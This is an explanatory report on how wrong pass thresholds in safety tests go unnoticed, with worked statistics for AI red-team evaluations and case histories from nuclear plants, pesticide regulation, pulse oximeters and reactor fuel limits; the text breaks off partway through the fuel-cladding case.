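# How wrong pass thresholds go unnoticed in safety testing, and which reviews catch them

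## What is an acceptance criterion, and in what ways can it be wrong?

An acceptance criterion is the rule that determines whether something passes a test. It specifies the quantity measured, the test conditions, the sample and the limit. Engineers write such rules for pressure vessels and reactor valves, drug makers for batches of tablets, and AI developers for new models. If the rule is wrong, testers can run the test correctly and still pass something unsafe.

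Suppose a company has built a chatbot and does not want it to explain how to make poisons. Its safety team sends the model 1,000 requests for such instructions, once each, and a program marks every answer as safe or harmful. The model passes if at most 1% of its answers are harmful. This whole procedure, including the 1% limit, is the *acceptance criterion*. The 1% is the *pass threshold*, and the program's rule for marking answers is the *scoring rule*. The 1% is also a *release threshold*, because the company has announced that it will add safeguards to any model above that level or withhold it.

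Now suppose someone writes 10% instead of 1.0% when typing up the test plan. A model that gives 60 harmful answers passes, although the team meant the limit to be 10. This is a *false pass*, a pass for something that does not meet the safety need behind the test. A *false fail* is a fail for something that does meet that need. For example, the scoring rule might count a polite refusal as harmful because it repeats the poison's name, and a safe model would fail. The model's builders would soon complain about that, but nobody has a reason to complain about the false pass. The typing slip is therefore a *silent threshold error*, a mistake in an acceptance criterion that produces false passes and no visible sign of trouble.

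The company has a few chances to catch the mistake. In an *independent check*, a colleague would work out the limit from the original risk analysis without first seeing the 10%. In a *primed check*, the colleague would receive the finished plan, 10% included, and confirm that it looks right. *Document routing*, the rules for who receives, reviews and approves a document and its later changes, determines whether the plan reaches the person who knows where the 1% came from. The team could also test a *known-bad sample*, such as an old model that gives harmful answers to 5% of these requests. If the old model passes, something is wrong with the test. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out the best performance a model can give, for instance by rewording requests, allowing more tries or adding tools. A team that sends each request once, in plain words, has learned little about what a determined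 poisoner could get.

### From harm to pass or fail

An acceptance criterion is the result of several steps, each of which loses information. Its designers start from a harm to avoid (deaths by poisoning), turn it into a safety requirement (the model must almost never give usable instructions), choose a quantity to measure (the share of harmful answers), set a limit (1%) and reduce the result to pass or fail.

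A requirement meant to prevent a harm can fail to reflect how severe and how likely that harm is. Older industries try to capture both by stating the requirement as a probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that using ability as a proxy for risk often leaves out circumstances such as who might want to misuse the model.

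Part of a requirement can also be lost when it is turned into a measurable quantity. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy", in which designers first replace the idea of safety with a set of prompts and then replace the model's answers with a number. Halving a toxicity score need not halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has established how the two relate. They also show that a refusal rate leaves out how often people make each kind of request. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content, which look like similar results. But requests of the second kind are more common in real conversations. Multiplying each failure rate by how often such requests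 occur gives about 1 harmful answer in 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 in 100,000 for hateful or toxic content.

A limit expresses a judgement about acceptable risk as a number, and the reasons for that number can easily be left in another document. The International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH), which agreed drug rules for Europe, Japan and the United States, tried to prevent this. Its *Specifications* (1999) requires the manufacturer to justify each "acceptance criterion", a term it uses more narrowly than this report does, for the limit alone. The justification should rest mainly on the results actually obtained. That is sensible when the tested batches resemble those that patients took in trials, but it also means that the limit partly reflects what the manufacturer can achieve.

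A measured value can also differ from the true one. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), calls an item conforming if its true value lies within the permitted interval. Testers have only an uncertain measurement of that value, so an item just outside the interval may measure just inside it. ISO/IEC (2012), in guidance on the same problem, uses the established names for the two resulting risks: the consumer's risk is that of accepting a non-conforming item (a false pass), and the producer's risk is that of rejecting a conforming one (a false fail). Testers can lower one risk by moving the limit, but this raises the other.

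Reducing each result to pass or fail then discards the size of the error. *A narrative review about regulatory acceptability standards for clinical assays* (Krouwer, 2021) points out that two blood-test results, one just inside the limit and one just outside, have nearly the same error, so it makes little sense to treat one as harmless and the other as harmful. A glucose reading of 350 when the true value is 30 could lead someone to give insulin to a patient whose blood sugar is already dangerously low, yet it counts the same as any other result outside the limits. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or wholly on such pass/fail proportions.

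### Checking the product and checking the rule

Engineers distinguish verification, which compares a product with its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether the product serves the need. NASA's *Product Validation*, a chapter of guidance for its engineers, describes verification as proving that "the product was done right" and validation as proving that "the right product was done". GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* attributes a similar pair of questions, dated 1984, to the software engineer Barry Boehm.

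A requirement also needs validating. SEBoK's *System Validation*, part of a reference work on systems engineering, describes this as making sure that the requirement correctly translates what the stakeholder needs. An acceptance criterion is a requirement in this sense. If a criterion requires a pressure vessel to hold 30 bar, verifying the vessel means confirming that it did, while validating the criterion means asking why 30 bar was chosen and whether the pressure in use will ever reach 40 bar.

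Verification cannot reveal a wrong threshold, because it takes the threshold as given. The chatbot team could repeat its test a hundred times, get about 6% each time and pass the model each time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI safety testing, makes the same point about benchmarks, which can reproduce the same score while systematically missing much of what they are supposed to measure. Such benchmarks lack construct validity, which a measure has when it represents the thing it is named after. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 language-model benchmarks with 29 expert reviewers and found patterns in the phenomena, tasks and scoring chosen that undermine the conclusions people draw from the benchmarks.

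NASA warns that systems sometimes complete verification and then fail a critical phase of validation, which causes delay and extensive rework. Even so, this outcome is fortunate, because validation caught the problem before the system went into use.

### The kinds of error

The simplest errors are in the limit itself. It may have the *wrong number or unit*, as when a vessel that should hold 20 bar is tested at 20 pounds per square inch, which is about 1.4 bar. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Dispositioning of Technical Specifications That Are Insufficient to Assure Plant Safety* (1998) describes a reactor whose licensed minimum level of cooling water may have been too low for some accidents. The limit may also have the *wrong direction or boundary*. If one failed valve in ten should stop the work, but the plan sets the limit at "more than one" instead of "one or more", work will continue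 after the first failure.

A criterion can also measure the *wrong quantity*. For example, inspectors might measure the thickness of a vessel's wall when the danger is cracked welds. For tests of AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks), *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) gives a strict standard called task validity, under which an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. If the task has a shortcut, the test measures whether the agent can find the shortcut instead of whether it has that ability.

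*Wrong test conditions* are harder to see, because the quantity and the number may both be right. Reactors have charcoal filters to catch radioactive iodine after an accident, and engineers first assumed that hot, humid air was the most severe test for them. The NRC's *Laboratory Testing of Nuclear-Grade Activated Charcoal* reports that cool, humid air proved worse, so the old test could overestimate how well the filters worked. AI benchmarks may have a similar flaw when they test only a single question and answer, because real users hold conversations. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 68% of the benchmarks use isolated single exchanges.

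A criterion can rely on the *wrong population or sample*, so that the tested items do not represent those that matter. Krouwer notes that standards for blood tests let evaluators discard some results, such as those from testing the wrong sample. Chemists find this reasonable because the instrument did not cause the error, but in ordinary use a doctor will still act on such results, which the evaluation has excluded. Some benchmark designers choose samples more loosely. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, that is, on whatever items were easy to get.

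A *wrong statistical rule* allows a stronger conclusion than the sample supports, or can be met without the property that matters. US regulators generally expect 95% of a new blood test's results to fall within limits, and Krouwer objects that this places no bound on how wrong the other 5% may be. Testing more samples reduces the uncertainty about how common large errors are, but only slowly. If 300 samples show no large error, one can be 95% confident only that large errors make up no more than 1% of results, because at a true rate of 1% the chance of 300 clean results is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%.

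*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe. The headline score, F1, combines the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct with the share of unsafe records that the model catches. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" is therefore right 52.7% of the time and catches every unsafe record, which gives it an F1 of 0.69. That beats five of the 21 real models in the comparison, all of which could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. On balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both kinds of record, the same program scores 0.5, the same as random guessing.

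Many criteria compare a result with a reference standard that is treated as correct, but the *reference standard can be wrong*. If a workshop calibrates all its gauges against one faulty master gauge, they will agree with each other and all be wrong. For drugs, ICH asks that a reference material have a quality appropriate to its use, and notes that manufacturers often test it with methods beyond the routine ones. In AI tests, the reference is often an answer key written by a person, including any mistakes that person made.

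Finally, *a limit that was once correct may no longer be right*. The NRC mentions a plant where the licensed fuel limits were set without error, but a new fuel design and changes to a control system may have left them too weak to prevent damage. INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, therefore continues validation after release, asking "Do we still have the right system?" Limits that refer to other products can change in effect even if their wording stays the same. Some AI developers judge a new model by the risk it adds to that of existing models, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that each model can then pass while the total risk keeps growing.

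### Which direction is harmful

Whether a strict rule is safe depends on what the test is for. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) compared grading methods on open-ended questions, with 115 correct answers and 26 wrong ones. Exact matching, which accepts only the wording of the reference answer, rejected 48 of the correct answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers were paraphrases, and some were compared with a reference answer that was partly wrong. Exact matching would report a success rate of 48%, when the model's true rate was 82%.

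The strict rule undercounts this model's correct answers, which is unfair to it in a comparison with other models. But suppose the questions had been about building weapons, and the developer's release threshold was 60%. Under the strict rule, the model would have scored well below the threshold even though its true score was well above it. A looser rule, which accepts any answer that contains the reference answer, rejected 19 correct answers and accepted 2 wrong ones. Under that rule the model would have scored about 70%, and the developer would have had to act.

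| Purpose of the test | Scoring rule rejects correct answers | Scoring rule accepts wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models in a contest | Model ranks too low | Model ranks too high |
| Showing that a model is competent, e.g. in medicine | False fail | False pass |
| Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability | False pass | False fail |

Missing results raise the same difficulty. *Agentic Security* (2026), a study of AI tools for attacking computer systems, reports that many test programs count an attack as failed when they cannot score it, for example because the call ended in an error. As a result, people comparing attack tools will underrate some of them, and people testing whether a system can withstand attack will think it is safer than it is.

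False fails also cause harm, so tightening every limit is not a sufficient remedy. Krouwer imagines a very cheap glucose meter that fails the accuracy standard. People with diabetes who could not afford any other meter would probably be better off with it than with none.

### Mistake, leniency and fraud

A test can also give a false pass when its criterion is correct. The program that marks the answers may not have run. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) reports this among several faults that looked like ordinary results. Somebody may also have falsified the result. An independent check of the threshold would find neither problem. Original records, repeat tests on the same item and penalties are useful against falsification. Some cases lie between carelessness and deceit. The NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026) requires inspectors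 to look for "preconditioning", in which staff adjust equipment around the time of a test in a way that produces an acceptable result and may hide the equipment's actual condition. Under the same procedure, inspectors must separately verify that acceptance criteria have a proper technical basis.

A limit can also be lenient on purpose. The people who set it may have weighed cost against safety in good faith, or they may have wanted the product to pass. Either way, a colleague who repeats the calculation will get the same number, because the calculation contains no mistake. Stating the reason for the limit helps, as does having it approved by someone who has the power to refuse it and nothing to gain if the product passes.

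A limit that is wrong through an honest mistake can stay in place after the operator discovers the error. The operator with the doubtful water level found the problem itself and told its staff to keep the level higher, which dealt with the immediate danger. It drafted a request to correct the licence but then put it off, and the regulator learned of the problem only after about a year. The NRC accepts such internal instructions as a short-term measure, but it expects the operator to correct the limit promptly and will consider enforcement action if the operator does not.

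## Why does a wrong threshold give no warning?

People investigate a test result when it causes them trouble, and a fail causes much more trouble than a pass. If a limit is too strict, the manufacturer has to scrap good products or delay a launch, so its engineers have good reason to ask whether the limit is right. If the limit is too lenient, the product ships and the team moves on. *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute NIST, points out that these two errors, the producer's risk and the consumer's risk, hurt different people. The producer sees the fail at once and can ask for a new limit, but the consumer has usually never heard of the test and may be harmed years later without suspecting that the test was at fault.

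A wrong limit changes an outcome only when a result falls between the wrong limit and the right one. At the Kewaunee nuclear plant, the licence required certain emergency pumps to deliver 200 gallons of water a minute, but the routine test required only 160. As long as every pump delivers at least 200 gallons, such an error leaves no trace in the test records. If a pump wears and its flow drops to between 160 and 200, it should fail, but the records still show a pass. An inspection in January 1997 uncovered the mismatch, and according to the NRC (1997), all the plant's pumps of this type were below the licence requirement.

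### How long discovery takes

If nobody checks the limit itself, the error comes to light only when a false pass leads to a failure and someone traces that failure back to the test. The average wait is then:

Mean wait in years = 1 ÷ (tests per year × share of results between the two limits × chance that such a false pass causes a failure traced back to the test)

As an invented example, suppose a laboratory runs 50 tests a year, 2% of the results fall between the two limits, and 5% of those false passes cause a failure that someone traces to the test. The laboratory then issues one false pass a year, and the error takes 20 years on average to be discovered. By then, the laboratory will have passed about 20 items that should have failed. If the rates stay constant, there is a 37% chance that nobody has found the error after 20 years, and it could last much longer.

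If the limit is instead too strict by the same amount, 2% of results again fall between the wrong limit and the correct one. These are false fails, and engineers trace perhaps 80% of them to the limit. The mean wait for the first traced fail is 1 ÷ (50 × 0.02 × 0.8) = 1.25 years, or 15 months.

The last factor in the formula can be far below 5%, because the item must encounter the conditions in which its weakness matters, it must fail, and investigators must then look beyond the item to the test that passed it. An emergency pump may never encounter those conditions, since it has to deliver its full flow only in an accident. The middle factor shrinks as products get better, because fewer results come near either limit. A wrong limit on well-made emergency equipment can therefore go unnoticed for the equipment's whole life.

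### The operating characteristic curve

When a test uses a sample, the outcome depends partly on luck, so a bad product can pass and a good one can fail. Engineers describe this with an *operating characteristic curve*, which plots the chance of passing against the true failure rate. A perfect test would pass every product below the acceptable rate and fail every product above it. In a real test, the chance of passing falls gradually as the failure rate rises, and a mistake in the pass rule shifts where that fall occurs.

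A team needs 299 trials with no failures to show with 95% confidence that a product fails less than 1% of the time, by the same arithmetic as for the blood tests above. Quality engineers use the same figure. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* gives it as the number of failure-free tests required for 95% confidence in 99% reliability.

Suppose the person writing the test plan turns "show that the rate is below 1%" into "pass if the observed rate is below 1%". The two phrases look alike, but the second allows two failures out of 299, a rate of 0.67%.

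| True failure rate | Chance of passing, no failures allowed | Chance of passing, two failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 99.6% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 81% |
| 1% | 5% | 42% |
| 2% | 0.2% | 6% |

A product with a true failure rate of 1% is now about eight times as likely to pass. If a product just passes, with two failures, the team can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 2.1%. To allow two failures and keep the original claim, the team would need 628 trials.

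The top row of the table helps explain why nobody objects. Under the correct rule, about a quarter of very good products fail, and their makers will complain. Under the wrong rule, almost all of them pass, so the mistake looks like an improvement. If the team tests 20 such products and all of them pass, that should seem odd, because it would happen only about one time in 400 under the correct rule. But only someone who has worked out the curve would know to expect failures.

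Correct rules sometimes fail too many good products. *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk* (Truett, 2013), a guide for US defence testers, gives the example of a system that may fail at most 10% of the time and is tested in 50 trials. If the testers want at most a 10% chance of passing a system that just misses the requirement, they can allow only one failure. A system that fails 5% of the time, half the allowed rate, then has only a 28% chance of passing.

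Truett's remedy is to choose two failure rates, one that should usually pass and one that should usually fail, and to accept some risk in between. If those rates are 10% and 20%, the testers might allow six failures in 50 trials, and a system with a 20% failure rate would pass 10% of the time. Allowing seven failures raises that to 19%, so changing one digit in a test plan can nearly double the risk to the user. Truett adds that the calculation holds only if every trial is run under the same conditions.

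### What a clean result can prove

AI developers often report that red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour, found nothing. With too few trials, "no harmful answers" can be a very lenient threshold, even though it looks like the strictest one a developer could set. Kaur (2026) calculates how lenient it can be in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs. The mathematics is simple, and Kaur credits the central idea to a 1983 medical statistics paper.

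Kaur compares two possibilities: the model has an unacceptable harm rate *p*, or half that rate. If the developer tries *n* independent prompts, the chance of a clean result, meaning no failures, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ in the first case and (1 − *p*/2)ⁿ in the second. Both values lie on the same operating characteristic curve, and their ratio gives the strength of the evidence. With 299 prompts and *p* = 1%, the chances are 5% and 22%, so a clean result multiplies the odds of the lower rate by about 4.5. Under the miswritten rule that allows up to two failures, the chances are 42% and 81%, so a pass multiplies those odds by less than 2.

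The same ratio gives the number of prompts needed for a chosen shift *K*, which is roughly 2 ln(*K*)/*p*. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts if the harm rate is 1%, 4,602 if it is 0.1%, and 46,049 if it is 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. The widely used AdvBench has 520, and a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers to them 59% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even a model with a harm rate of one in a million will give one harmful answer a day on average if it receives a million queries a day.

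Comparing two models is harder still. A developer needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a 1% harm rate.

Kaur also argues that for common harms a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The calculation is correct, but both results favour safety, so it does not show that a clean result outweighs a failure. With 520 prompts and a harm rate of 1%, a clean result shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of about 14 and one harmful answer by about 7, because a model with that rate would give about five harmful answers. Kaur acknowledges in the text, but not in the abstract, that a single harmful answer can favour safety. A harmful answer that testers can reproduce also proves that the model can give it, and no number of clean results can disprove that.

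All these figures depend on the prompts being independent. Test designers often write prompts in families by rewording a template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose 300 prompts come in 12 families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers within a family. By Kaur's rough correction, they give about as much information as 88 independent prompts. Kaur prefers a more exact calculation using the beta-binomial distribution, by which a model with a 1% harm rate would give a clean result about 23% of the time instead of 5%.

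The formula also assumes the scoring rule is accurate. If the rule misses half of the harmful answers, a true rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the model has a 22% chance of getting through 299 prompts with no harmful answers detected.

A larger problem is that the test prompts may not resemble real ones. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real user queries. Unless there is reason to think the model behaves the same way on test prompts and real ones, a test that finds no harmful responses puts no upper limit on the harm rate in use. The comparison covers only ordinary users, and Kaur concedes that the test prompts may be closer to what attackers send, of which no large public collection exists.

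Most tests also take only one answer, or a few, for each prompt. One answer drawn at random is enough to estimate the average harm rate across prompts, but it reveals little about what happens when someone repeats a request. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests. When they took one answer per request, built from the model's most likely words, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Llama also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, until the researchers had sampled about 1,000 answers per request.

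Kaur's conclusion that very rare harms are out of reach applies to counting harmful answers, and other methods need fewer trials. Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of each model and corrected for the difference. This let them estimate harm probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, 10 to 20 times fewer than plain counting needs. With that saving, testers can measure rarer harms, but the rarest are still out of reach. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

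*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce harm and extrapolated from the ten most likely to do so. The forecasts for the worst prompt in a much larger set were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. They rely on test prompts and real prompts coming from the same source, an assumption that Kaur's comparison calls into question.

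Skilled red-teaming can also provide strong evidence from few trials if it separates dangerous models from acceptable ones. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so a single failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model is acceptable by nine. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds, its failure would be no evidence of safety, and neither is a pass on a test that no model can fail. To learn how often the campaign succeeds against dangerous models, a developer has to try it on a model known to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result.

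### Why people trust a wrong limit

A long record of passes is weaker evidence that a limit is right than it appears. In the hypothetical laboratory with the 20-year wait, a wrong limit has a 61% chance of lasting ten years without a traced failure. A correct limit would also last ten years without one, so this record should raise the odds that the limit is right by a factor of less than 2. If the limit is wrong, the laboratory will have passed about ten bad items by then.

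People may also take a pass as proof of something the test did not measure. US reactor operators test their safety pumps under a code from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, which allows a pump's performance to fall 10% below a reference value before the operator must act. The test tracks wear, but many operators also used it to show that a pump was strong enough for an accident, a requirement that depends on the plant's own safety analysis. At Point Beach, the cooling-water pumps that had passed were on average 12.4% weaker than that analysis assumed. The NRC listed similar mismatches at other plants, found through inspections rather than failed tests.

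| Plant and pump | Routine test accepted | Plant's safety documents required |
|---|---|---|
| D.C. Cook, charging pumps | 10% loss | at most 8.5% loss in one unit, 2.5% in the other |
| Prairie Island, auxiliary feedwater pumps | 10% loss | at most about 4% loss |
| Kewaunee, residual heat removal pumps | 1,330 gallons a minute | 1,400 gallons a minute |
| Fort Calhoun, auxiliary feedwater pump | 990 psi at 200 gallons a minute | 1,079 psi at the same flow |

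A figure such as "10%" is easy to copy because it can be applied to any pump, and it doesn't show which accident the pump has to handle. A copied limit can also become wrong even if the percentage stays the same. At Grand Gulf, a cooling pump had to add at least 124 psi of pressure. Its reference value was about 139 psi, so a 10% loss still left about 125. After the plant rebuilt the pump in 1996, it reached only 131.9 psi, and the operator adopted that as the new reference value. The 10% allowance then let the pump pass at 118.8 psi, below the required 124.

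Old test conditions also persist when one document refers to another. By the time engineers learned that cool, humid air was the harder test for charcoal filters, many plants' licence specifications already referred to an earlier guide, according to the NRC's *Generic letters*.

When a result contradicts the trusted test, people tend to blame the other instrument and miss the error, as the makers of the Hubble telescope's mirror did when they discounted tests that showed its flaw. This can be reasonable each time. Suppose the trusted test is wrong once in 100 times and a rougher check once in five. If they disagree, the chance that the trusted test is at fault is only about 4%. But if four separate rough checks all disagree with it, and their errors are independent, the chance rises to 72%. Staff who dismiss each result without counting the earlier ones will keep estimating the chance at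 about 4%.

Averaging test results can also hide a problem. In 1988 the NRC warned operators that when two pumps run side by side at low flow, the stronger one can block the weaker one and damage it. Staff at the Sequoyah plant averaged several tests, found a pressure difference of 11.1 psi between their two pumps, and concluded that it was too small to cause trouble. The problem was discovered at the plant in 1989, and the NRC's *Information Notice No. 90-61* (1990) warned that the same conditions would probably arise in a small accident and could destroy the weaker pump.

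## How long have wrong criteria survived in engineering and medicine, and what exposed them?

Wrong criteria have lasted for years in fields with strict regulators and several layers of review. The five cases below come from pesticide control, nuclear power, medical devices and astronomy, and each criterion was wrong in a different way. The error behind the Hubble telescope's blurred images went unrecognised for nine years, and an error in the safe dose of an insecticide went unrecognised for 48 years.

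### A safe dose calculated from incomplete data

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that Dow Chemical created in the late 1960s. When the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides whether to allow a use of such a chemical, it compares people's expected exposure with a dose it considers safe. Regulators usually calculate the safe dose by taking the *no-observed-adverse-effect level* (NOAEL), the highest tested dose at which researchers found no harmful effect, and dividing it by safety factors. If the NOAEL is double what it should be, the safe dose normally is too.

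In March 1972, Frederick Coulston and colleagues at Albany Medical College reported to Dow, their sponsor, on a study in which they gave people chlorpyrifos. They put the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) at 0.03 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. In *Flawed analysis of an intentional human dosing study and its impact*, Sheppard, McGrew and Fenske (2020) repeated the analysis with the original statistical method and concluded that the figure should have been 0.014.

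A University of Washington press release, *Data omission in key EPA insecticide study shows need for review* (2020), explains the difference. Coulston's team left some data out of the main comparison but used the same data in two other parts of the study. Sheppard and her co-authors call the unexplained omission a form of data falsification, but an honest mistake would have had the same effect on the limit.

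Leaving out data tends to raise a NOAEL. With fewer measurements, only a large effect is statistically significant, and researchers who find no significant effect at a given dose may record that dose as harmless. A weak study therefore tends to produce a more lenient limit than a strong one. The design of the 1972 study made this worse by preventing the team from comparing the three dose groups in a single analysis.

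Even 0.014 may be too high. Sheppard and her colleagues reanalysed the study using statistical methods, available since 1982, that can follow the same person's measurements over time. They found that the chemical's effect on the body built up during the study, and that the study had not identified a safe dose. The EPA was still relying on the study in the 1980s but did not reanalyse it.

The study also escaped other reviews. It was never peer-reviewed, according to *Chlorpyrifos and Chlorpyrifos-Oxon*, a survey of research on the chemical's toxicity. In 2006 the EPA set up a board to examine studies that had used human subjects, and that board could have caught the error. Richard Fenske, who co-wrote the reanalysis with two others, sat on the board. He says it never reviewed the Coulston study because Dow formally asked it not to.

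Sheppard says Coulston's study was the basis of policy for more than 15 years, during which the EPA approved the use of chlorpyrifos inside homes. In 1998 the agency cut its reference dose, the daily intake it treats as acceptable, to 0.0003 milligrams per kilogram, a hundredth of Coulston's NOAEL. It did so to meet new requirements for protecting children, not because anyone had noticed the missing data. Sheppard found the omission 22 years later, using the study's own data and method.

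How much harm the error did is less certain. Sheppard, the reanalysis's lead author, believes that the EPA allowed uses it would otherwise have refused, but the press release does not identify any approval that depended on the difference between 0.03 and 0.014.

### Valves tested without the force of an accident

Nuclear plants rely on motor-operated valves to control water and steam in an emergency. Some of these valves are normally open and must close against the rush of water or steam if a pipe bursts downstream. In the routine test, operators timed how long each valve took to open and close, usually with no pressure or flow in the pipe. A valve could therefore pass the test and still fail to close when a pipe burst.

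The omission was more serious because of the motor's torque switch, which protects the valve from damage by cutting the power when the motor's torque reaches a set limit. If that limit is too low, the motor can stop before the valve has closed against a strong flow. In an empty pipe the valve meets little resistance, so it may close on time even with a bad setting. The NRC's *Safety-Related Motor-Operated Valve Testing and Surveillance* (Generic Letter 89-10, 1989) states that the timing test was not designed to verify these settings.

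The routine test came from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers code, which also set the 10% pump allowance described above. US regulations required operators to follow the code. In a later paper, NRC staff wrote that plants needed tests "beyond those previously accepted" to satisfy the agency's regulations. Operators could therefore pass the required test without any assurance that their valves met the safety requirement behind it.

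The first general warning came in November 1985, when the NRC asked operators to check the switch settings of valves in several important systems. The results suggested that valves would fail under accident conditions much more often than anyone had estimated. Meanwhile, the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory was testing full-size valves against the flow from a simulated pipe break. In February 1989, it reported at a public meeting that some valves might face forces their designers had not taken into account, and that the equations the industry used to choose motors might underestimate the force required.

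Engineers had chosen the motors with equations that might be too optimistic for a pipe break, and the routine test never produced the conditions that would have revealed an error. The Idaho researchers also doubted that anyone could work out the right settings from tests at low or moderate pressure. In a follow-up letter, the NRC said that operating experience, valve problems and research had led it to conclude that the code's focus on timing and leakage was insufficient.

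Generic Letter 89-10 asked operators to work out the largest pressure difference each safety-related valve might face, set its switches accordingly, and test it at that pressure or flow where practical. They had until mid-1994 or three refuelling outages, whichever was later. The NRC estimated that each operator would spend 2,000 hours just assessing the request, gathering data and preparing replies. In October 1990 the NRC (1990) issued a supplement on the results of the valve tests it had sponsored.

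The new criterion also had gaps. The NRC did not ask plants to simulate a broken pipe, which would rarely be possible in a working reactor. Where engineers could not test a valve at full pressure, they could use results from other valves, or calculations until better data arrived. Setting the torque switch higher also carried a risk, since a motor that pushes hard enough to close a valve during an accident may strain it when the pipe is empty. The NRC kept the old timing test because it can reveal wear and exercises the valves regularly.

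It is hard to say how long the weak criterion lasted in total. The general letter came more than three and a half years after the 1985 warning, and the deadline for completing the new tests was at least five years after that.

### Oximeters tested on too few people with dark skin

A pulse oximeter shines light through the skin, usually at a fingertip, to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. If it reads too high, medical staff may not realise that a patient is short of oxygen. Manufacturers test a new model by comparing its readings with blood samples from healthy volunteers, and it passes if the overall error is small enough. A model can therefore pass even if its readings are far off for a small group of people.

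Suppose a manufacturer tests an oximeter on 15 people, two of whom have dark skin. The readings are wrong by 5 percentage points for those two and by 1.5 points for the other 13. The pass threshold is a root-mean-square error of 3 points, an average that gives extra weight to large errors. The oximeter's result is √((13 × 1.5² + 2 × 5²) ÷ 15), or about 2.3 points, so it passes. If half of the volunteers had dark skin, the result would be about 3.7 points and the same oximeter would fail.

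Al-Faruque writes in *Stakeholders* (2025), a regulatory news report, that the US Food and Drug Administration acted after reports that many pulse oximeters already on the market gave inaccurate readings for people with darker skin. In January 2025 the agency proposed new test recommendations in *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which names skin pigmentation as one of several factors that can affect accuracy.

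According to the broadcaster KTVZ, the FDA's draft calls for testing oximeters on at least 150 healthy participants, with at least 25% in each skin colour group on the Monk Skin Tone scale, a set of reference skin colours. Manufacturers would also have to display a warning that accuracy can differ with skin pigmentation. The FDA said when it announced the draft that it wanted studies to cover the whole range of skin pigmentation.

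A larger and more varied sample would not be enough if manufacturers still judged only the overall error. In the invented example, raising the share of people with dark skin to 25% brings the overall error to 2.8 points, and the oximeter still passes. To catch the problem, testers also have to set a limit for each group or for the difference between groups. A larger sample makes the comparison between groups more reliable, because testers can learn little from two people about everyone else with similar skin.

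Some commenters on the draft wanted the FDA to justify the larger sample and to align its recommendations with an international standard that was still being prepared. The FDA's recommendations do not bind manufacturers, and in April 2026 its website still labelled the document a draft and "Not for implementation". The fault is public knowledge, but the agency has not finished replacing the criterion.

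### A limit for new fuel applied to old fuel

The uranium pellets in a reactor sit inside long zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. If the reactor loses its cooling water, the cladding heats up and reacts with steam. Part of the metal turns to oxide, and oxygen spreads into the rest and makes it brittle. The tubes may then shatter and spill the pellets, which would make the core harder to cool.

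In 1973, after a lengthy hearing, US regulators set two limits to prevent this. In a calculated accident, the cladding must not get hotter than 1,204°C, and no more than 17% of it may oxidise. An emergency cooling system passes if the calculation stays within these and several other limits. The regulators took the 17% limit from tests on cladding that had never been inside a working reactor.

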